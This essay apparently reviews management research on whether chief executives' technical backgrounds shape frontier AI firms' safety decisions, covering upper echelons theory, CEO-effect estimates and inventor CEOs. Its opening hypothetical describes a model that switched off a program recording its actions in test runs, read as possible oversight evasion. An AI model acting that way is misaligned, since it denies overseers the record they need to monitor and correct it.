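# Does leaders' technical expertise shape the safety decisions of frontier AI firms?

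## How could a leader's background affect a safety decision?

Frontier AI firms develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some of their chief executives made careers as scientists or engineers, others in business or investing. Since the 1980s, management researchers have studied whether such differences change what a firm does, mostly in older industries such as manufacturing and airlines. No large study of AI firms seems to exist, so any answer about them must rely on inference from those industries and on a small number of cases.

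Suppose a frontier AI firm plans to release a model on Monday. On the Thursday before, testers find that in 3 of 200 simulated office tasks, the model switched off a program that records its actions. Two of the testers think this could be dangerous in real use. The head of product thinks the model misread ambiguous instructions. A proper follow-up would take three weeks, and a competitor expects to release a similar model in two. The chief executive can release the model on Monday, delay it while engineers change it, or delay it only until further tests establish why it switched off the program.

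This is a safety decision, meaning a choice that trades speed, cost or capability against the risk of harm. The odd result and the two testers' worry form an internal warning, which is a concern about possible harm that comes from staff, test results or advisers inside a firm before anyone knows the outcome. On the Thursday, this warning is one of many, most of which may come to nothing, though it would look obvious after an accident. A chief executive who stopped for every warning would never release anything, so somebody has to tell the serious ones from the rest. It is at least plausible that technical expertise (knowledge gained by training or work in the science or engineering behind the product) helps with this.

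There are several kinds of technical expertise, and they could lead to different decisions here. A chief executive with research expertise knows how to design experiments and would see that three runs are thin evidence. They might want more runs, or might be too curious about what the model can do to give the three much weight. Someone with engineering expertise would look for a fix, such as removing the model's permission to stop other programs, and might be satisfied with it too soon. Operations expertise comes from running a system for customers day after day. That experience makes it easier to grasp that a failure rate of 1.5% means 15,000 failures in a million tasks, but people who do this work also learn to keep delivery dates. Someone with safety expertise knows how systems fail and how hazards escape notice, and would probably ask what the other tests missed.

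Those are guesses about tendencies, and management researchers have mostly grouped careers differently. *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review of the field by Bekos and Chari (2026), describes a division between "output" functions, which include marketing and research and development (R&D), and "throughput" functions, which include production and accounting. Managers from output functions tend to favor innovation and growth, while those from throughput functions tend to favor efficiency. This scheme groups research scientists with marketers, and production engineers with accountants. A study that just labels chief executives "technical" may therefore be averaging people with opposite tendencies.

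### From experience to choice

Upper echelons theory is the usual account of how a leader's career could affect a decision. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that managers' backgrounds partially predict an organization's strategic choices and performance. Hambrick (2007), in *Upper echelons theory*, restated the premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities greatly influence how they interpret their situations and, through that, what they choose. A popular form of the idea is common in the press. For example, VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, uses the AI chiefs' motives to help explain their business strategies.

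The theory starts from bounded rationality, the observation that people have too little knowledge and too little computing power to analyze everything in front of them. They take shortcuts, and their experience supplies the shortcuts. Bekos and Chari describe three filters that work in sequence, and the Thursday test shows how each might operate:

- **Limited field of vision.** Managers direct their attention to only part of what is going on. A chief executive who came up through sales may spend the day with customers and never open the test report, while a former researcher may read such reports every week.
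- **Selective perception.** Managers take in only some of what they look at. Of two people who read the same twenty pages, one may remember the overall pass rate and the other the three strange runs.
- **Interpretation.** Managers give a meaning to what they have taken in. The three runs can look like a software bug, a flaw in the test, or an early sign that the model evades oversight.

How a problem is diagnosed settles much of a safety decision before the chief executive compares options. A bug calls for a patch, a flawed test calls for no action, and a model that evades oversight is a reason to stop.

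These steps happen inside an executive's head and are hard to observe, so Hambrick and Mason recommended measuring things on the public record: age, education, time in the firm, and functional background, meaning the kind of work in which a manager made a career. They conceded that "some important but complex psychological issues are bypassed" in this way (quoted in Stimpert and Duhaime, 2008, *How Influential is Experience?*).

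Studies of the steps the theory bypasses, such as what executives notice and believe, have had mixed results, and this is the theory's weak point. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, a field study, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that the area in which top executives had worked had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organizations' surroundings. Stimpert and Duhaime surveyed executives of large diversified firms about how such firms should be run and found no association between those beliefs and the executives' careers. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated two older experiments that had produced conflicting results. They traced the conflict to procedure, as managers perceived more broadly when the experimenters encouraged them to identify more problems. Where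 experience did matter, it was mostly associated with noticing less, which Beyer and colleagues called "selective imperception".

If that carries over to the Thursday meeting, how someone words the question to the chief executive ("is there anything here that should stop us?" or "list everything that could go wrong") could affect the decision as much as the chief executive's degree. It also suggests that a specialist might overlook a problem even in their own field.

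A chief executive usually doesn't decide alone. Hambrick and Mason thought that a firm's choices could be predicted better from the backgrounds of its whole top management team, meaning the chief executive and the other senior executives, than from the chief executive's background alone. Later researchers narrowed the team to the managers who handle the particular decision. For a model release, those might be the heads of research, safety and product. A chief executive from finance who relies on a strong head of safety may therefore decide much as a scientist would.

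### Room to choose

A leader's background can shape a decision only if the leader has a choice. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the term managerial discretion in 1987 for a manager's latitude of action. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015) explain in *Managerial Discretion* that the concept was meant to reconcile two camps. Population ecologists held that sunk investments, law and habit make organizations inert, so managers change little. Strategic choice theorists held that managers' strategies determine what happens to organizations. If discretion varies, each camp can be right in some settings. Discretion depends on the industry, the organization and the manager's own character.

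Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst (2013), in *(How) Does discretion change over time?*, turn the 1987 definition into a formula:

discretion = MA ∩ ZoA

MA is the set of options the manager is aware of. ZoA, the "zone of acceptance", is the set of options that powerful parties such as the board or large investors would tolerate. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two sets. Suppose the investors would accept a Monday release with or without the risky permission, but no delay. A chief executive who doesn't know the permission can be removed has one option, while one who knows this from working as an engineer has two. Expertise can therefore give a leader more options as well as influence which one they choose. But expertise alone cannot expand the zone of acceptance, so if delay lies outside it, even a leader who understands the warning perfectly cannot delay the release.

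There is decent evidence that leaders' characteristics matter more when leaders have more discretion. Bekos and Chari report that the characteristics of top teams had more influence on strategic change in the computer industry, where managers have wide latitude, than in natural gas, where they have little. Wangrow and colleagues describe a study of US airlines in which managers' ages, education and time in post were correlated with their firms' strategies only after deregulation. Much else changed for airlines in those years, but comparing an industry with its own past at least removes differences between industries.

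On balance, AI firms look like places where a leader's background could affect decisions. Wangrow and colleagues report that when academics and analysts rated 17 industries, growth and heavy R&D spending went with more discretion and heavy capital investment with less. AI firms grow fast and spend heavily on both research and data centers, so these ratings point in both directions. But few binding rules limit AI firms in the United States. Rogelberg (2025) also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI firm Anthropic, as "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of firms and individuals make the decisions about AI's future, which suggests that leaders like him have wide discretion. According to Bekos and Chari, executives under heavy job demands fall back on experience and disposition, and a release date four days away is a heavy demand. The case for AI leaders' discretion is tentative because,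 according to *The concept of managerial discretion in corporate governance*, nobody has built and tested a measure of discretion that covers all three of its sources.

### Three rival expectations

**Experts understand warnings and act on them.** One old version of this view is a complaint about its absence. Robert Hayes and William Abernathy argued in 1980 that American industry was declining because finance-trained chief executives had, in words that Stimpert and Duhaime quote, "no special expertise in any particular industry or technology", and so starved research and investment. Amodei has made a moral version of the case. In a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos, which Chiang, in *Read With Me*, paraphrases, Amodei contrasted AI firms led by scientists with those led by entrepreneurs of the social media generation, and said that scientists have a long tradition of taking responsibility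 for the technology they build. (Amodei is one of the scientists.)

Technical expertise could affect a leader's safety decisions through comprehension or conscience, and the two would produce different patterns of delay. If it works through comprehension, expert chief executives should delay for warnings that later prove sound and proceed despite false alarms. If it works through conscience, they should delay more often whether or not the warnings are sound. Both mechanisms should reduce accidents, so a lower accident rate would not show which is at work. Opinion surveys cannot settle the matter either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which 72% wanted safety research to have more priority, but the survey covered only researchers, and wanting more safety research is different from postponing one's own product.

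**Experts trust their own judgment too much.** People who hold this view point to how success affects leaders. *The origin of failure* (2017) describes how hubris leads chief executives to overestimate their capabilities, accept higher risks and espouse overly simple formulas for success. *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer* says that powerful and highly successful leaders hear "yes" much too often, or hear nothing when people mean "no". Both works are about successful leaders in general, so applying them to technical experts is an inference. It is an easy one to make, because a chief executive who helped invent the method being tested has good reason to feel confident, and junior testers have good reason to keep quiet.

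If this view is right, chief executives with technical expertise would overrule warnings in their own field more often than warnings outside it, and would give detailed reasons. Their firms would also have fewer objections on record because staff had stopped raising them, so having few recorded objections would be a bad sign.

**Background matters little beside money, competition and rules.** This view follows that of the population ecologists. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both made that call in September 2026, amid fears that the industry was racing ahead of its safety measures. They took the same public position although Amodei is a scientist and Altman's career was in start-ups and investing. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds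 that putting the agreement into practice is harder. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and an engineer by training, called the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips on which AI firms train their models, so Huang's commercial position predicts his opinion better than his engineering background does.

Critics apply the same reasoning to the warnings. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggest that the two firms are seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. Alexander replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is a fair point about their sincerity, but it doesn't show how sincere leaders would act four days before a release.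 If incentives mostly determine safety decisions, firms in similar positions should decide alike whoever leads them, and a firm should change its conduct when its rivals or regulators do, even under the same chief executive.

### How to read a regression result

Most of the measured evidence on these expectations comes from regression, a statistical method for estimating how much an outcome differs, on average, when something else differs. Take product recalls, the withdrawal or correction of products already sold because they are defective or unsafe, and write

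recalls = a + b × technical + e

where "technical" is 1 if the chief executive has a technical background and 0 if not, a is the average for firms with non-technical chiefs, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number b is the regression coefficient. If b is −2.4, firms with technical chiefs have on average 2.4 fewer recalls. Researchers call a coefficient statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero, by convention less than one time in twenty. Significance is no guide to size: in a large enough sample a trivial difference can pass.

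A control variable is an extra factor that a researcher adds to the equation to compare like with like. In an invented example, 100 firms have technical chiefs, 80 of them small and 20 large, and 100 have non-technical chiefs, 20 of them small and 80 large. Every small firm has one recall in ten years and every large firm has five, whoever runs it. The technical group then averages 1.8 recalls and the other group 4.2, which gives the coefficient of −2.4. Adding firm size as a control reduces the coefficient to zero, because firms of the same size have the same number of recalls under either kind of chief. But researchers can control only for factors that somebody has measured, and a cautious firm may choose a cautious engineer as its leader for reasons that no data set includes.

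A coefficient of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. If expert chief executives prevent some accidents because they understand the warnings, and cause about as many because they overrule their staff, the average effect will be near zero, just as it would be if background made no difference. A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases from counts of recalls or accidents, and would need records of individual warnings, including false alarms, and of how the chief executive responded to each.

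## How much of what a firm does depends on its chief executive?

A chief executive's background, including technical expertise, can hardly explain more of a firm's conduct than the chief executive's overall influence does. Researchers measure that influence as the CEO effect, the share of the differences in firms' results that they can attribute to who the chief executive is. Nearly all the estimates concern profits, which thousands of firms have reported every year for decades.

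To measure a chief executive's effect, a researcher collects a figure such as return on assets (profit divided by total assets) for many firms over many years. The variance of these figures, which is their average squared distance from the mean, measures how much they differ. The researcher first predicts each figure from the average for its calendar year, which captures booms and recessions, then adds the industry, the firm and finally the chief executive to the prediction. Each factor's share is the extra variance explained when that factor is added. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) cites a 2007 study of US firms as typical. In that study, the year explained 4% of the variance, the industry 12%, the firm 19% and the chief executive 13%, with 52% left unexplained.

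The estimate depends heavily on the order of the steps. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports a CEO effect of 18.0% with the chief executive put last and 52.8%, from the same data, with the chief executive put first. The usual practice is to put the chief executive last, so that the CEO effect includes only what nothing else accounts for. This is cautious, but it could hide an effect of expertise. If a firm always appoints engineers, and the engineers keep it safe, the calculation attributes that safety to the firm rather than to its chief executives.

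Quigley and Hambrick applied the method to 1,015 US firms. For return on sales, the CEO effect rose from 4.1% in 1950–1969 to 16.2% in 1990–2009, while the industry's share fell from 38.7% to 3.7%. With multilevel modeling, which accounts for the grouping of years within chief executives, chief executives within firms and firms within industries, the CEO effect rose from 8.6% to 26.4%. In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had already proposed a technique that gives a much larger effect than either of these, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) generally confirmed their result in a bigger sample in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*. Most estimates are near 15%, according to Quigley and Graffin. Older work found larger effects in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, which suggests the figure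 for AI firms would be above average.

### How much of the effect is luck?

Even if profits were pure luck, a chief executive who stayed five years would have a five-year average somewhat above or below the firm's norm, and the difference would be counted as a CEO effect. *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) tested how much this matters by replacing real returns with random numbers and leaving the firms, industries and chief executives unchanged. The true CEO effect was then zero, but the measured effect averaged 13.3% of the variance over 100 trials, compared with 17.7% for real returns. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

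The 13.3% is no mystery. In pure noise, each extra category in the prediction accounts on average for about one part in N of the variance, where N is the number of observations. Every firm has at least one chief executive, so only the additional ones count:

chance share ≈ (chief executives − firms) / firm-years

In Quigley and Graffin's version of the data this is (3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348, or 10.9%, and their own random trials gave 11.0%. (Fitza's figure is higher mainly because Fitza kept chief executives who served a single year.) Quigley and Graffin then repeated the comparison with two methods that allow for the number of categories:

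| Method | CEO effect, real returns | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel modeling | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin's argument is stronger than Fitza's. Fitza subtracted the amount of luck found in purely random data. In the real data, the four factors explain more than half the variance, so there is less luck that could be mistaken for the effect of a chief executive.

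But Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method one uses. The 2014 random numbers were independent of each other, but real luck often lasts. For example, demand for a product may happen to stay high for four years of one CEO's term, and neither adjustment in the table removes such a streak. So the CEO effect on profits is probably real, but it could be anything from a few percent to about a fifth.

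Profit may also be a poor guide to safety decisions. A chief executive can order a three-week delay but can't order higher profits, so the share that depends on the chief executive could well be larger for safety decisions. Wealth and Society's *HEC Paris study links CEO influence to a 30% difference* hints at this, reporting a CEO effect of about 30% on firms' social responsibility, though social responsibility is very different from the handling of a test result.

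### Managers who change firms

A manager who spends a whole career at one firm is hard to separate from the firm. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, therefore followed slightly more than 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more large US firms, about 600 firms in all. They estimated an equation of this form:

policy = year + firm + the firm's current condition + manager + e

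Here "policy" might be the firm's debt, its R&D spending or its number of acquisitions. The manager term is the same at both firms, so it measures the habits a manager brings from one to the other. Adding the manager terms raised the explained share of variance by more than four percentage points on average, by five for R&D and by about 11 for acquisitions. Managers in the top quarter raised return on assets by about three percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much. Bertrand and Schoar also found that managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies and that managers from older generations were more conservative, which is some evidence that background matters.

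To check whether firms were already changing and hired managers to suit, Bertrand and Schoar treated each manager as having joined the second firm three years before the real date. The link between the manager's record at the first firm and policy at the second almost disappeared, so the changes came after the manager arrived. They conceded that a board might delay changes it had already planned until the new manager arrives, and they did not present their estimates as causal.

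Later work has weakened the case considerably. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) separated chief executives' departures for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as a death, from those connected with the firm's situation, such as a dismissal. After the unrelated departures, firms' policies changed no more than usual. After the others they changed a lot, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. In other words, leaders may well differ, but boards pick the leader who will make the changes they want. An earlier version of the paper, which the three researchers summarized in *Managers Who Lack Style* (introduced by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms and found no significant abnormal change in investment, debt or profitability after the unrelated departures. The 2013 paper also suggests that managers do not carry their styles from one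 employer to the next.

*Revisiting managerial “style”* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. When it randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, the invented careers "explained" company policy about as well as the real ones. This is the problem Fitza described, and it leaves little reason to trust the gains in explained variance, although the timing check is harder to dismiss. For AI firms, this means that a chief executive's conduct at a previous company is weak evidence of what they will do at the current one.

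### Chief executives in the hospital

Illness removes a chief executive for a while without anyone choosing a replacement. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched the records of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 with the national patient registry. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half as large an effect. The absence from work is longer than the hospital stay. Employees who spend four to six days in the hospital miss 39 days of work in the year, compared with seven for those who have no stay.

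Causation could run the other way if a failing business makes its chief executive ill, or if chief executives put off treatment until business is slack. Bennedsen and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at illnesses that stress does not cause, and when they looked only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would put off treatment. The effects were larger in firms without boards. They were also larger in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated employees, two conditions that describe AI firms well.

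This study is the most convincing evidence here that chief executives matter, but it concerns the job more than the person. Losing a chief executive for 39 days would do damage even if all chief executives were identical. The study therefore supports the claim that someone has to be in charge, but it is much weaker evidence on whether that person should be a scientist or a banker.

### The matching problem

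Many studies have examined chief executives' backgrounds. In *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2016) statistically pooled the results of 308 studies in a meta-analysis. Chief executives' tenure, formal education, earlier careers and positive view of themselves were all significantly associated with their firms' strategic actions. Those actions were in turn significantly associated with later performance. Earlier careers were also directly and positively related to performance. Chief executives with experience of a particular task tended to lead firms whose strategies matched that experience.

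Upper echelons theory predicts that last result. But the same result would appear if chief executives had no influence and boards hired people whose experience suited a strategy they had already chosen. This is the matching problem. Because firms choose their leaders, a link between a leader's background and an outcome may reflect the kind of firm that hires such leaders. Pooling 308 studies reduces random error, but if most of them share this bias, their average does too.

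The problem can be severe with accidents. Suppose 50 firms are in a risky field where 20% have an accident in a given period, and 50 are in a mature field where 5% do. Technical leaders run 80% of the risky firms, because the technology there is new and hard to understand, and 20% of the mature ones. Suppose also that a leader's background has no effect on accidents.

| | Technical leaders | Other leaders |
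|---|---|---|
| Risky field | 40 firms, 8 accidents | 10 firms, 2 accidents |
| Mature field | 10 firms, 0.5 accidents | 40 firms, 2 accidents |
| Total | 50 firms, 8.5 accidents | 50 firms, 4 accidents |
| Accident rate | 17% | 8% |

Technical leaders appear to double the risk of an accident. Suppose they in fact prevent a quarter of the accidents their firms would otherwise have. Their firms' accident rate would fall from 17% to 12.75%, which is still well above the 8% at other firms, and a careless reader would conclude that firms should avoid engineers.

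Controlling for the field would give the right answer in both cases, but boards also act on things that aren't in any database, such as a recent near miss that led one firm to hire an engineer. Studies of inventor chief executives have the same problem, as does any comparison of frontier AI firms, which are also far too few for statistical controls.

A chief executive's background may not have the same effect at every firm. Duarte (2025) summarizes a study of how more than 1,100 chief executives in six countries spent their time. The study sorted them into hands-on "managers" and "leaders" who worked mostly through high-level meetings, and found that the effect of each type depended on whether it suited the firm's needs.

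### What sudden deaths can and cannot fix

A board that dismisses its chief executive usually wants other changes too, so comparing the firm before and after mixes the effect of replacing the chief executive with the effects of those changes. Sudden deaths, such as those in plane crashes, help separate these effects because the board doesn't choose when they happen. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives who died in office at listed US firms between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. They left out ten suicides, which poor results might have caused, and found no sign of poor share returns in the two years before the sudden deaths.

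Share prices fell by an average of 1% over the four days around the news of a chief executive's sudden death, a change too small to distinguish from zero. But they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Profitability also changed little on average, though the changes varied unusually widely between firms. Investors' first reactions helped predict which firms would fail. Over three years, the third of firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

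This partly answers Fee and colleagues, whose sample of 109 deaths combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in profitability after deaths from illness, so mixing the two kinds could have diluted the effect. Individual chief executives seem able to matter a great deal, but their recorded characteristics explain little about how. Shareholders tended to lose when a young chief executive died and to gain when an old one did, but together the characteristics of chief executives and firms that the study measured explained only a small part of the variation in share prices.

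Planned retirements and long illnesses are less useful as natural experiments. A planned retirement gives the board years to prepare a successor and perhaps a new strategy. Jenter and colleagues point out that the longer a chief executive is ill, the more of a choice staying in office becomes, and that choice may depend on how well the board does its job.

When a chief executive dies suddenly, the departure is random, but the board still chooses the successor. If the board replaces an engineer with another engineer, there is no change of background to study. If it appoints an accountant, it may have done so because the firm had already solved most of its technical problems, which is the matching problem again. Each death also allows a comparison of only two people, who differ in much besides their training. And share prices measure value to shareholders, who might welcome the loss of a chief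 executive who kept delaying products for safety.

The sample is also too small to test this. Suppose that 30 of the 152 sudden deaths replaced a technical leader with a non-technical one, and that 5% of such firms would normally have a serious accident in the following year. The expected number of accidents would be 1.5, or three if the change of background doubled the risk. But even if the change had no effect, there would be three or more accidents almost one time in five.

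## Do technically trained chief executives spend more on research and take more risks?

Serious accidents are too rare for most statistical tests, but firms report their R&D spending every year and file thousands of patents. Researchers therefore know much more about how technical leaders spend money and invent things than about how they handle danger. A leader who bets heavily on unproven research would not necessarily release an unproven product, though the two risks may seem similar.

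Barker and Mueller (2002), in *CEO Characteristics and Firm R&D Spending*, studied how a firm's R&D spending relative to its competitors varies with its chief executive. According to *WANT INNOVATIVE CEO'S?* (2002), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, they took 172 firms from Business Week magazine's company lists for 1989 and 1990 and subtracted the average R&D spending per employee in each firm's industries from the firm's own. A firm that spent $12,000 per employee in an industry averaging $9,000 would score +$3,000. The subtraction keeps drug companies from scoring higher than steelmakers just because all drug companies do a lot of research. However, because the measure divides by the number of employees, a firm can raise its score by laying off factory workers, without spending more on R&D.

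Firms spent more on R&D when their chief executives had significant career experience in engineering, R&D or marketing. Chief executives with advanced science-related degrees spent more and those with law degrees spent less, while an MBA made little difference. Among chief executives with a college degree, the amount of further education had no significant link with spending. Age had the strongest link of any trait, with older chief executives spending less, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How CEO Characteristics Affect R&D Spending*.

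Together, the chief executives' traits accounted for 11% to 14% of the variance in relative R&D spending, after controls for time and ownership. A typical estimate of the whole CEO effect on profits is about as large. The traits included age and shareholdings, so a technical background alone must account for less.

The marketing result also makes it hard to attribute the effect to technical knowledge. Marketers and researchers both come from the "output" functions that Bekos and Chari describe, and they may share a preference for growth without sharing scientific knowledge. In the press release, Barker explained the result by saying that technical careers and education teach people to value innovation. But a leader can value innovation without understanding a test report, and valuing it could make the leader more impatient with such reports.

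The link may also arise from hiring, since a firm that plans to spend heavily on research may look for an engineer to run it. But Barker and Mueller found that the links between traits and spending were stronger for chief executives who had been in office longer, which suggests that hiring is not the full explanation. If boards had only picked people to suit a budget, the fit should have been good from the start. However, boards may keep the chief executives who suit them and replace the others, which would produce the same pattern.

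### Chief executives with patents

A chief executive can hold an engineering degree without ever having made anything new. In *Inventor CEOs*, Islam and Zein (2020) looked instead for hands-on experience, and counted as an inventor any chief executive with at least one patent in their own name. They traced the inventing history of 935 chief executives of listed US high-technology firms and compared the firms' patents over 17 years from 1992 (*Companies led by inventors produce better innovations*, 2019). About one firm in five had an inventor in charge. The bar was low, since 48 of the 150 inventor chief executives identified in the paper's 2018 version had exactly one patent, though Steve Jobs of Apple had 222.

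In that version, firms led by inventors spent an extra 1.56% of their total assets on R&D; the average across the whole sample was 8.72%. They also filed more patents the following year than firms of similar size, age and R&D spending in the same industry, and later patents cited theirs more often, a common measure of influence. Islam and Zein put the difference in the number of patents at about 35%. (The usual way of converting their coefficient would make it about 62%, so the direction is more certain than the size.) The link was more than twice as strong for chief executives whose own patents had been influential. It also held after controlling for whether the chief executive had a technical degree or had founded the firm.

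The most informative comparison is within firms. Using 430 of the patent office's classes of inventions, Islam and Zein found that firms filed more patents in the classes where their chief executives had earlier patents. The difference was 22% in the 2018 version of the paper and 36% in the published one, as they report in a summary. General inventiveness wouldn't explain this, because a firm that makes both antennas and batteries should then do well in both, even if its chief executive has patents only in antennas. Patents in the classes chief executives knew were also worth more, but the estimated difference grew from $549,000 per patent to $10.6 million between the two versions, so it deserves little weight. A chief executive who just gave money to a favorite field would probably get more patents there but worse ones, so the higher quality suggests some skill at choosing projects.

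To test whether inventors cause the difference, Islam and Zein looked for "plausibly exogenous" departures, meaning ones that probably had nothing to do with the firm's inventions. A departure qualified if a health problem caused it, or if it was voluntary and the firm announced it at least six months ahead. In the 2018 version, 77 of 372 changes of chief executive qualified, and in 15 of those a non-inventor took over from an inventor. Islam and Zein matched these with 26 firms where one non-inventor followed another, and calculated

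effect = (after − before, where an inventor left) − (after − before, at matched firms)

This difference-in-differences estimate removes the general effect of changing chief executives. The number and influence of patents fell at the firms that had lost an inventor chief executive and rose at the matched firms. At the firms that had lost an inventor, patents fell in the patent classes where the departing chief executive had experience and did not change notably in the others.

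That last detail is good evidence that the person mattered, because general disruption would have hurt every class. But there were only 15 departures, and the board chose each successor, possibly with months to plan. Islam and Zein reply that boards may have had to settle for non-inventors, because inventors who can run a company are scarce and the pools of possible replacements were unusually small. This is plausible, but a board that had decided to give up on antennas might well have chosen a non-inventor too.

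### New fields or familiar ones?

A firm with more patents could be exploring unfamiliar areas or refining what it already sells. Two studies of inventor chief executives have conflicting findings on which is the case.

Bostan and Mian (2019), in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation*, found that firms led by inventors did more to pursue new technological trajectories. These firms also had more patents that were heavily cited and more that were never cited, which Bostan and Mian interpret as tolerance for failure. A change to an inventor chief executive was associated with 13% to 31% more patents and 37% to 59% more citations, depending on the model. Some chief executives filed their first patent while already running the firm, and results improved afterwards. Because this compares the same person at the same firm, differences in fixed talent can't explain the improvement,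 but the firm may have started inventing more for some other reason and the chief executive's name ended up on one of the patents. Bostan and Mian concede that chief executives may get involved when their firms need innovation.

Harrison, Boivie and colleagues (2024), in *Inventor CEO involvement and firm exploitative and exploratory innovation*, found the reverse in S&P 1500 firms from 1994 to 2010. Chief executives who kept patenting in office led their firms toward "exploitative" innovation, which builds on technology the firm already has, and away from "exploratory" innovation, which goes beyond it. The effect was stronger for chief executives promoted from inside and strongest for founders. It was weaker for those hired from outside and at firms whose directors had experience in a broader range of industries, and it faded when the chief executive stayed out of the laboratory. *Step Out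 of the Lab*, written by one of the researchers for INSEAD Knowledge, puts the increase in exploitative innovation under founders at 20%. It suggests that founders are attached to the invention that made them successful, that busy chief executives have no time to learn a new field, and that staff notice what interests the boss and work on that.

Part of the disagreement may come from whom the researchers counted. Bostan and Mian's inventors include people who filed their last patent decades earlier, while Harrison and colleagues were interested in those still inventing. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the chief executives who filed a first patent in office were also still inventing.

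The two groups also measured different things. A patent can build on familiar technology and still become famous, so a firm can have more extreme successes and failures without leaving its field. The share of exploratory patents can also fall while their number rises. Suppose a firm files 60 exploitative patents and 40 exploratory ones under a non-inventor, and 90 and 50 under an inventor. Exploratory patents have risen by a quarter, but their share has dropped from 40% to 36%. Bostan and Mian could find more exploration at this firm, while Harrison and colleagues could find a tilt toward familiar technology. Mays Business School's *The Innovation Paradox*, a summary of Harrison and colleagues' work, describes the tilt as a 15% difference in proportions.

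*Management by Originals* (Kang and Zhu, 2025) found that S&P 1500 firms led by inventors changed their strategies more than other firms did, especially when the chief executive had had a varied career. According to *Outside CEOs and innovation* (2018), R&D became less productive under chief executives from outside the firm, possibly because they lacked technical knowledge of the field. Taken together, the studies suggest that hands-on experts are good at judging work close to their own and may give too little attention to other work.

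### Overconfidence

Inventors in Islam and Zein's sample were also more overconfident, on average, than other chief executives. The usual measure of overconfidence, from the economists Malmendier and Tate, is based on stock options, which give an executive the right to buy the firm's shares at a fixed price. Most chief executives already have much of their wealth tied up in the firm, so when they are free to use their options and the share price is far above the fixed price, it makes sense to cash in and diversify. Those who keep their options seem to expect the share price to keep rising.

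Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, built a small model of why such people might innovate more. An able chief executive who tries something new succeeds with probability p, and a less able one with the lower probability αp. Investors think the two types are equally common. An overconfident chief executive, with overconfidence o between 0 and 1, overrates their own chance of being able, and so expects to succeed with probability

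½(1 + o)p + ½(1 − o)αp

The overconfident chief executive's estimate exceeds the investors' by ½ × o × p × (1 − α). With p = 0.6, α = 0.5 and o = 0.5, investors see a 45% chance of success and the chief executive sees 52.5%. In the model, tougher competition does the most harm to less able chief executives, which lowers α. If α falls to 0.2, investors see 36% and the chief executive sees 48%, so the error grows from 7.5 percentage points to 12. The reward for success also grows, because success is then better evidence of ability. Overconfident chief executives should therefore innovate more than others, and by a wider margin where competition is fierce.

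The data fit. Across 290 large US firms and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994, the arrival of an overconfident chief executive went with 25% to 35% more patents, weighted by citations. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* adds that such chief executives spent about 15% more on R&D. The link was stronger in competitive industries, and overconfident leaders more often took their firms in a new technological direction. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found something similar for 1993 to 2003, but only in innovative industries. (Guo, Huang and Lu report a similar link for overconfident directors.)

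Overconfident chief executives also make expensive mistakes. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite Malmendier and Tate's finding that share prices react worse when these executives buy other companies. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) lists failed pioneering products and inaccurate forecasts among the other results of overconfidence.

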